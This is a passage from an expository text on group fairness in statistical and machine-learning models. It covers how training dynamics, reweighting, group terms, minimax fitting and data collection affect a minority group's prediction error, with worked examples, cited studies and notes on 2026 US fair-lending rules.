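Without a penalty, the two cases have identical errors. A moderate penalty nearly removes B's excess error in one case and doubles it in the other.

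*Early stopping* has an effect similar to that of a strong penalty. Large models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If the slope starts at zero, it passes through the smaller values in the table before it reaches the unpenalised fit. Subramonian and colleagues treat a training time of t as a penalty of 1/t. This approximation is rough, but they cite a proof that stopping early gives at most 1.69 times the error of the matching ridge regression.

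With a strong penalty or very short training, the joint model's gap was about the same as the gap between separate models, but only because all the models then predict close to zero for everybody. As training continued, the ratio of the two gaps generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than rows and fell below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and rows were nearly equal, the ratio first fell and then rose.

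Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty or the stopping time by checking both overall error and amplification on held-out data. Tuning the penalty on overall error alone would mostly tune it for the majority. Their suggestion is sensible, but it requires separate models for comparison and enough minority rows to measure error on that group.

### Why the majority's pattern often comes first

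Each step of gradient descent adds up the changes that would help individual rows, so a group with most of the rows largely determines the step's direction. Bachoc and colleagues prove that under strong imbalance, and some conditions on the smoothness of the error, a step that reduces the overall error also reduces the majority's error almost everywhere. The exceptions are near solutions that are best for the majority alone, where reducing the overall error further means helping the minority and may slightly raise the majority's error.

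The swapped example, with slopes of 1 in A and 2 in B, has such a region. Starting from zero, training improves predictions for both groups until the slope reaches 1. As the slope then rises to its final value of 1.10, A's excess error rises from 0 to 0.01 while B's falls from 1.00 to 0.81. Stopping at a slope of 1 would give B the same predictions as a model trained only on A's rows.

In the original example, with slopes of 2 in A and 1 in B, longer training has the opposite effect. B's excess error falls to zero as the fitted slope rises to 1, then climbs to 0.81 as the fitted slope approaches 1.90. So the majority-first pattern is common but not universal, and it depends on where training starts.

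Bachoc and colleagues use a one-parameter example to show how slow the final stage of training, which they call debiasing, can be. The majority's best value is 0, the minority's is 1, and the minority's error counts a hundredth as much as the majority's. Starting from −2 with a typical step size, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's best value and roughly 450 more to cover 99 per cent of the remaining distance to the value that minimises the weighted total error.

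However, the joint solution in that example is 0.0099, so the second stage lowers the minority's excess error only from 1.00 to 0.98. Longer training brings a model closer to the minimum of the overall error, which for a rigid model is the pooled fit. Standard linear regression software solves for that fit directly, so the gaps in the earlier sections remain even when training is complete.

### How much extra training the minority needed

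A flexible network may be able to fit both groups, in which case the second stage of training can narrow the gap much further. To measure how long this stage takes, Bachoc and colleagues recorded when training accuracy reached 90 per cent overall and when it reached 90 per cent for the minority. They express the delay between the two as a percentage of the time taken to reach 90 per cent overall.

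On Adult, the census data used in earlier examples, a neural network needed 416 per cent more training for the minority. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the figure was 45 per cent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs. When one class was cut from 5,000 training images to 50, ResNet18, a standard image network, needed 292 per cent more training. The extra training fell to 164 per cent with 500 images in that class, 113 per cent with 1,500 and zero with 4,000.

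The next table shows the results of the extra training with 50 images. The first two percentage columns are for plain gradient descent, and the last is for AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

| Network | Parameters | To reach 90% accuracy | To reach 99% accuracy | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 62% | 326% |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291% | 53% | 401% |
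| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 61% | 465% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 70% | not reported |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 157% | 50% | 369% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 34% | 220% |

Bachoc and colleagues conclude that larger models shorten the delay but don't remove it. This is true within the ResNet family, but design seems to matter as much as size. VGG19 has more than twice as many parameters as VGG11, yet its delay is about the same at the 90 per cent threshold and longer at 99 per cent. A delay expressed as a percentage can also fall simply because overall accuracy takes longer to reach the threshold.

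These results are limited evidence about demographic groups, because none of the three experiments compares a demographic majority with a demographic minority. In CIFAR-10 the minority is a class of object. In Adult it is women with high incomes, who make up 3 per cent of the training set, and all other women count as part of the majority. Within each of these minorities, every member has the same correct answer, so the two experiments measure how long a model takes to start predicting a rare answer. Only EuroSAT has a minority defined by the inputs (images with a bluish tint), and it had the shortest delay of the three data sets.

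All the delays are also measured by accuracy on the training data, which a flexible model can raise by memorising individual rows. Bachoc and colleagues showed how much this matters by training XGBoost on the Adult dataset in stages. XGBoost builds up a prediction from many small decision trees.

| Training time | High-income women, training data | High-income women, test data | Everyone, test data |
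|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55% | 53% | 86.8% |
| 8 seconds | 67% | 60% | 86.8% |
| 38 seconds | 80% | 60% | 86.2% |
| 83 seconds | 85% | 60% | 85.8% |

The first 8 seconds of XGBoost training improved test accuracy for high-income women. The next 75 seconds raised their training accuracy by 18 points but did not improve their test accuracy, and overall test accuracy fell slightly. In the image experiments, however, late training also raised the minority class's accuracy on test images. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training for imbalanced data. The XGBoost result suggests following that advice only while the minority's held-out error is still falling.

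### Tests on recent tabular models

The newest models for tables of data are *tabular foundation models*. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network that its developers trained on millions of synthetic data sets. It takes a new data set's training rows as part of its input and predicts the outcomes for the other rows without being retrained. It is far more flexible than a regression, so it is a useful test of whether flexibility closes the gap in error between groups.

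A comparison in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that larger models and longer training do very little by themselves to reduce the gap. The paper compares new models, trained partly to reduce gaps between groups, with TabPFN version 2.5, XGBoost and logistic regression on 12 tasks. Its main measure is the equalised-odds gap, which compares the groups' true positive and false positive rates. The reported percentages imply that TabPFN's average gap was about 8 per cent smaller than logistic regression's and 7 per cent larger than XGBoost's, although TabPFN was 1 to 2 per cent more accurate than either.

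Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. The new models' gaps were 43 to 86 per cent smaller than TabPFN's, but their accuracy was 5 to 11 per cent lower. Training a model to minimise average error doesn't favour closing a gap unless doing so also lowers the average.

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, removed 70 per cent of a chosen subgroup, such as women with long working hours in Adult, from the training data and compared the results with those from a complete sample of the same size. The table gives the equalised-odds gap in Adult, averaged over race and sex.

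| Model | Complete sample | Subgroup mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small neural network | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| TabPFN | 0.29 | 0.34 |

TabPFN's gap grew less than logistic regression's but ended at least as large as those of the random forest and the small network. Results on the other data sets were inconsistent. In the bank customer and law student data, removing the subgroup narrowed the gap for every model. Each training set had only 500 rows. The researchers also chose which people to remove partly by their outcomes, so the experiment changed the group's size and its makeup at the same time.

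### Tests on large image models

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models that accept both pictures and text, including four families with between 4 billion and 109 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether a person has wavy hair, without training on the data sets used in the test. They were more accurate on average than smaller, specially trained models, but differences between demographic groups remained, and model size was only weakly related to fairness.

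In the networks that Tan and colleagues trained themselves, the optimiser, learning rate and starting weights affected the gaps more than the number of layers did. This is consistent with Bachoc and colleagues' finding that delays differed between network families. However, these results cannot isolate the effect of a dominant group, because nobody outside the developers knows each group's share of the large models' training data. The open models tested are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

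Model size and the amount of training data may also have separate effects. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Larger models tended to be more accurate when both matched (rank correlation 0.52), but the correlation was only 0.16 when both conflicted with the type of car. The amount of training data remained correlated with accuracy in every subgroup. The unusual pictures resemble a minority for which the majority's shortcut fails, although they are not a demographic group.

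## Choosing a correction

A larger model rarely closes the gap by itself. An analyst who has traced a minority's extra error to the pooled fit can add inputs to the model, reweight the rows, or collect more data. All three assume the labels are accurate, because group terms and extra weight on the minority both build recording errors into the predictions for that group.

### Group terms and separate models

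In the running example, giving each group its own intercept and slope lowers both errors to 1.00. The cost is that B's coefficients then depend on B's rows alone. If the inputs are normally distributed, a regression with k coefficients fitted to n_B rows has an expected excess error of

noise variance × k / (n_B − k − 1).

The formula is a special case of a theorem by Fallah and colleagues. The theorem also implies that no other method using the same rows can guarantee a lower error for every possible set of true coefficients.

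A separate fit is more accurate for group B than the pooled fit when the error from estimating it on B's rows alone is smaller than B's excess error under pooling. With 20 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a pooled excess error of 0.81, this takes roughly 46 minority rows. The table gives the minimum number of rows for other cases.

| Number of inputs | Pooled excess error 0.81 | Pooled excess error 0.10 | Pooled excess error 0.01 |
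|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 56 | 506 |
| 20 | 46 | 221 | 2,021 |
| 100 | 225 | 1,101 | 10,101 |

A small misfit therefore takes a lot of data to correct. In the warfarin example, the wrong slope for VKORC1 added between 1 and 2 per cent to Black patients' squared error. If that were the only difference between the groups, a separate regression on 253 patients would reduce squared error only if it had fewer than five coefficients.

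Near the break-even point, averaging the predictions of the pooled and separate fits gives a lower error for B than either fit alone. The pooled fit's error for B is mostly systematic and the separate fit's is mostly random, so averaging reduces both. With 46 rows in the 20-input case, each fit has an excess error of about 0.8, and their average has about 0.4. Penalizing large group terms has a similar effect, and cross-validation can set the strength of the penalty.

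If the groups differ only in level, B needs just one coefficient of its own. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a shared slope and separate intercepts, the intercept adds about 1/n_B times the noise variance to B's error. Ten minority rows would add 0.1, far less than the 7.29 of excess error that pooling causes in Case 2. But in the paper's experiments, groups with few training rows sometimes did worse when the model had group membership as an input, probably because they had too few rows to estimate anything specific to the group.

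### Inputs that explain the difference

Sometimes the groups differ because of something that could be measured directly and added to the model as an input. In the kidney equations, cystatin C accounted for part of the difference. In the college example, an input for whether a school offers Advanced Placement courses would keep the model from penalising students who had no chance to take them. If both groups follow the same curve, as in Case 3, adding that curve to the model is enough.

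These corrections can lower the minority's error without raising the majority's, and they don't require knowing anyone's group. An analyst should try them before any correction that lowers one group's error by raising the other's. They don't help in the running example as it stands, because people with the same x need different predictions.

A flexible model given an input that merely identifies the group can exactly reproduce a term for group membership. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses membership openly.

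### Legal limits in the United States

Under American law, including a group term in the model risks *disparate treatment*, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or deliberately using a stand-in for it. If a pooled fit's errors lead to worse decisions for the minority, using it risks *disparate impact*, which means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group without adequate justification.

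Limits on group terms are strictest where predictions are used to decide who gets something. The usual reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules them out in lending, and Fallah and colleagues note that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models in hiring. Colleges have also been unable to use race as an input in admissions since the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023.

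Disparate impact has lost much of its federal backing in credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules under the credit act, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that changes how the act applies:

- It deletes the "effects test", the regulation's standard for disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), dates that standard to 1977 and links its removal to an executive order of April 2025.
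- It prohibits or restricts lending programmes that target customers by race, sex or religion, according to *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, by the law firm Steptoe.

The rule took effect on July 21, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the act. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

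The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29. The NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

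A lender in late 2026 faces less federal pressure to close the gap a pooled model leaves between groups, but still cannot safely do so by adding a group term. The lawsuits could restore that pressure without making group terms safer.

### Whether using group membership is fair

People disagree about whether a model should have a group term even where the law allows one. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, argue that leaving out group membership often harms the people it is supposed to protect. They modelled diabetes risk in survey data on 18,000 Americans, assuming that screening helps anyone whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. A model without race or ethnicity gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15 per cent, below the cut-off, but close to 2 per cent of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. Under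 this model, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9 per cent of White patients would have one they didn't need.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument in *Algorithm Design*. They call a model's inputs *group-balanced* if each group's own best model predicts that group better than it predicts the other group. They prove that when inputs are group-balanced, as in the running example, excluding group membership is strictly worse for every policymaker in a broad class, from those who want the lowest total error to those who care only about the gap between the groups' errors.

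Those policymakers judge a model only by its group errors, though. Someone who thinks people with identical records should get the same prediction would still object to a group term, even if it lowered those errors. Greater accuracy also does not always benefit the person concerned. A more accurate diabetes score helps the patient, but SAT scores overpredict Black students' grades on average, so a group term would lower those students' predictions, and an applicant might reasonably prefer the pooled fit's overestimate.

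### Reweighting

If the model can't use group membership for predictions, the analyst can still use it in training to reweight the data. Reweighting multiplies each row's squared error by a weight. In the running example, giving every row from B a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally. The slope moves from 1.9 to 1.5, and the error becomes 1.25 for both groups.

Among 100 people, this correction raises expected squared error by 0.24 for each of the 90 members of A, a total of 21.6, and lowers it by 0.56 for each of the 10 members of B, a total of 5.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a large error matters than a small one, which cannot be determined from the data.

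Reweighting the groups to equal shares does not always equalize their errors. In the earlier case where B's inputs have a variance of 9, the pooled slope is 1.5. Reweighting moves it to 1.1, which overcorrects. A's excess error rises from 0.25 to 0.81, while B's falls from 2.25 to 0.09.

Weighting also makes the fit noisier, because a few heavily weighted rows strongly affect it. With 900 rows from A and 100 from B, giving each group the same total weight leaves the slope about as uncertain as an unweighted fit to 360 rows with the same noise. With 990 rows from A and 10 from B, the equivalent is about 40 rows. When both groups follow the same line, as in the control, weighting adds this noise without any benefit, because there is no gap between the groups to reduce.

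Methods that use group membership only in training can also harm some members of the group they are meant to help. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data in which work experience determined who was qualified and women had less of it. An ordinary classifier was 96 per cent accurate but hired women at 26 per cent of the rate for men. A method designed to equalise the rates did so by favouring long hair, which reduced accuracy to 74 per cent and led it to reject some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier would have hired. That method aimed for equal hiring rates, which is a different goal from equal prediction errors. In the running example, reweighting improves predictions for everyone in B except those with x at exactly zero, whose prediction stays the same. With many inputs, though, the average error for B can fall while predictions for some members get worse, so the analyst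 should also check the changes within the group.

### Subsampling

Subsampling balances the groups by discarding rows from the majority. Keeping all 100 rows from B and a random 100 of the 900 from A gives an average slope of 1.5, the same as weighting, but the slope's sampling variance is 1.8 times as large. This ratio approaches 2 as the imbalance grows. Least-squares software accepts weights, so there is rarely a reason to discard rows in a linear regression.

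Subsampling makes more sense when each training row takes a lot of computation to process, or when the model barely responds to weights. A model flexible enough to fit every training row exactly has no training error left to reweight. This may partly explain why Rolf and colleagues found that weights had little effect on random forests predicting income and online-course completion. In their logistic regression on book reviews, weights increased the error. If subsampling is the only practical option, the analyst can recover most of the lost precision by fitting several models, each with a different random subset of A, and averaging their predictions.

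### The minimax fit

Choosing equal weights means guessing how much correction the minority needs. A minimax fit instead uses the groups' errors to choose weights that make the largest group error as small as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this, framed as a game between a learner that fits models and a regulator that sets the weights.

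1. The regulator starts by giving each group's error a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner fits the model that minimises the weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error), where η is a small step size, so that badly predicted groups gain weight fastest.
4. The two players repeat the last two steps many times. The final predictor picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction.

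In the running example, the learner's first slope is 1.90, with errors of 1.01 in A and 1.81 in B. With η at 0.5, the first update raises B's share of the weight from 10 to 14 per cent, and the next slope is 1.86. The average slope settles near 1.5, where the errors in A and B are equal.

For two groups, about 3,500 rounds guarantee a largest error within 0.01 of the best possible, on a scale where no error exceeds 1. Each round is one weighted regression, so this is fast. Linear regression doesn't need the random choice among fitted models, because averaging their coefficients gives errors at least as low in every group. With two groups, it is simpler to try a range of weights and keep the best.

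Diana and colleagues tested the method on crime rates in 1,594 American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Under ordinary least squares, mean squared error was highest in communities where Black residents were the largest group and lowest, at 0.005, where White residents were. The paper gives the highest error as 0.3, which may be a misprint for 0.03. The minimax fit reduced the largest error to just under 0.02 and nearly equalised the errors of three groups, but raised the overall error. The researchers measured these errors on the same communities they used for fitting, with 133 inputs that included group membership, so the results do not show how well the fit would predict new communities.

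A second regression predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul from the weather, using 8,760 hours grouped by season. Errors on a held-out quarter of the rows were almost identical to training errors in every season. This is reassuring, but according to the paper's theory, the size of the smallest group limits how well the result carries over to new data, and here the groups are about equally large, with a few thousand rows each.

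Minimising the largest error is better than forcing all errors to be equal. On the bicycle data, equalising the errors raised them for autumn and winter and lowered none. On the Compas reoffending data, the minimax classifier's largest group error rate was about 0.325, while the equal-error method gave every group a rate between 0.38 and 0.39.

### When one group has noisier outcomes

The minimax fit compares total errors, which include each group's noise floor. Suppose B's noise variance is 3 and the running example is otherwise unchanged. B's error is then at least 3 whatever the slope, while A's is at most 2 for any slope between 1 and 2. The minimax fit therefore minimizes B's error alone, which gives B's slope.

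| Fit | Slope | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.9 | 1.01 | 3.81 | 1.29 |
| Smallest possible largest excess error | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.45 |
| Minimax | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.10 |
| Equal errors | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

The minimax fit lowers B's error from 3.81 to 3.00 but raises A's error to one unit above its noise floor. The last part of the change is especially wasteful, because reducing the slope from 1.1 to 1.0 lowers B's error by 0.01 and raises A's by 0.19.

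Minimax fitting can even increase the minority's error. If A's noise variance is 3 and B's is 1, the minimax slope is 2, and B's error rises from 1.81 under the pooled fit to 2.00.

Minimising the largest excess error avoids both problems because excess error excludes the noise. The slope is 1.5 in either case, and each group's error is 0.25 above its own minimum. In the algorithm, the regulator would use each group's excess error in place of its total error.

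For this correction, the analyst has to know the lowest error each group could have. Suppose there are 20 inputs, 46 rows from B, and a true noise floor of 1.00. A regression fitted to B alone has an average error of about 0.57 on those rows and 1.80 on new ones. Using 0.57 as B's lowest error would greatly exaggerate its excess error, and using 1.80 would hide nearly all of it. When data are that scarce, a moderate fixed weight is safer than a fit that depends on a badly estimated target.

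### The fairness-accuracy frontier

With a single slope and equal noise, every correction that leaves the inputs alone amounts to choosing a weight for B.

| Weight on B's error | Slope | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (pooled fit) | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.70 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
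| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

These pairs of errors lie on the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of pairs where one group's error cannot be reduced without increasing the other's. A slope of 2.2 gives errors of 1.04 and 2.44, which are not on the frontier because a slope of 2 gives smaller errors for both groups.

The first steps away from the pooled fit help B much more than they hurt A. Doubling B's weight to 20 per cent lowers its error by 0.17 and raises A's by 0.03, whereas going from 50 to 100 per cent lowers B's error by 0.25 and raises A's by 0.75. An analyst who is unsure how much to correct can stop after a small increase in B's weight. Another option is to set a ceiling on every group's error and minimise the overall error within that limit. Diana and colleagues give a second algorithm for this. In the running example, a ceiling of 1.50 gives a slope of about 1.71 and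 errors of 1.09 for A and 1.50 for B.

Liang and colleagues define the frontier more broadly, also counting a smaller gap as an improvement. If the inputs are group-balanced, the two definitions pick out the same points. If they are not, the broader frontier also includes models that are worse for both groups but have a smaller gap. In the case with noise variance 3 in B, for example, moving from a slope of 1 to 0.5 closes the gap but raises A's error from 2.00 to 3.25 and B's from 3.00 to 3.25. Members of either group would probably not want this change. To get there by reweighting, an analyst would have to give A's error a weight of −0.5 and B's a weight of 1.5, so that larger errors on A would count as an improvement in the fit.

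### Sampling error moves the fit along the frontier

Choosing a weight does not guarantee the errors expected at that weight, because an unlucky sample can shift error from one group to the other. Fallah and colleagues explained in 2025 why the overall error barely changes when this happens. If the fitted coefficients are slightly off target, each group's own error changes roughly in proportion to the deviation, but these changes have opposite signs and cancel in the weighted total. The weighted error therefore rises only with the square of the deviation.

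With equal weights, 900 rows from A and 100 from B, the slope in the running example typically differs from 1.5 by about 0.065. The equally weighted error rises only from 1.250 to 1.254, but B's error becomes either 1.32 or 1.19, depending on whether the slope is too high or too low, and A's moves the other way. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a version of the estimator that uses known input variances, that in large samples either group has a nearly even chance of ending up better off than intended.

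In their simulations, sampling error also moved the results towards the middle of the frontier, so a fit that put very little weight on one group gave results like those of a fit that put more weight on it. Analysts should therefore refit the model on resampled data and check how much each group's error varies. If B's error varies by 0.07 from one resample to the next, a difference of 0.02 in expected error is too small to justify choosing one weight over another.

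### When more data helps

Rolf and colleagues treat the make-up of the training data as something to design. They extend Chen and colleagues' learning curve for a group's error with a term for the total sample size:

σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the group's number of rows and n is the total. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own rows can reduce, the second is the part that anyone's rows can reduce, and δ is again the constant that more data cannot remove. The constants σ², τ² and δ may differ between groups.

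Under this model, overall error is lowest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1)). If p is 1 and σ² is the same for both groups, a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the population should make up 25 per cent of the sample. Oversampling a minority can therefore be worthwhile even if fairness is not a goal, because the majority already has so many rows that adding another reduces the overall error very little.

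Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could guide later data collection. They fitted the model to 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a larger sample. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But the chosen mix was unstable. For a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for the same genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent across ten different pilot samples.

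The formula also implies that adding rows from any group lowers every group's error, or at least doesn't raise it. This doesn't hold for a pooled fit when the groups have different slopes, as in the trial run, where adding rows from A alone raised B's error. Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in skin-lesion images from several studies. Leaving out the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, improved predictions for the other studies. The chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

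Once sampling error is small, collecting more rows from the minority group lowers its error under a pooled fit only by giving that group more weight. In the running example, with 900,000 rows from A and 100,000 from B, either collecting another 800,000 rows from B or multiplying the weight of B's existing rows by nine would lower B's error to 1.25.

In small samples, adding rows from B works better than reweighting. With 900 rows from A, increasing B's rows from 100 to 900 gives the same average slope as reweighting but a fifth of the sampling variance. The gain is larger when the model includes group terms. In a regression fitted only to B with 20 inputs, B's excess error falls from 0.25 with 100 rows to 0.02 with 900.

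Fallah and colleagues treat a group's share of the sample and its weight in the fit as separate decisions. An analyst can oversample B to learn about it and still weight it at 10 per cent. In their theory, the sample should follow the chosen weights when the groups' coefficients are similar, and include more equal numbers from each group when the coefficients are far apart. Rolf and colleagues mention harms that the model leaves out: collecting data from a small group can burden it with surveillance and risks bypassing consent. This is a good reason to try weights first when they would work as well.

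### From diagnosis to remedy

The order of the checks matters, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

1. Verify the recorded outcomes for a random sample from each group. If one group's labels are biased, correct them or choose a different outcome before changing the model.
2. Refit with group terms and compare the two models' errors on held-out minority cases. If the terms barely help and the group has enough rows to estimate them, pooling is not the main problem. Look for better inputs or better measurements, and leave the weights alone.
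3. If group terms do help, find out whether the difference is in the level or in the slopes, then look for a curve or a measurable input that accounts for it.
4. If a difference remains and both the law and the people affected accept the use of group membership, keep the group terms. Use a separate intercept alone for a difference in level. For slopes, compare the number of minority rows with the break-even number, and penalise the terms if the two are close.
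5. If the model cannot use group membership, fit it with several weights on the minority and list both groups' errors for each. Start with small increases, which cost the majority least. Use a minimax fit only if the groups have similar noise floors.
6. Collect more minority rows if the minority's error varies a lot between resamples, or if group terms would help but there are too few rows to estimate them. If the sample is already large and the model has to stay pooled, change the weights instead.
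7. Measure both groups' errors again on rows that played no part in any of these choices.
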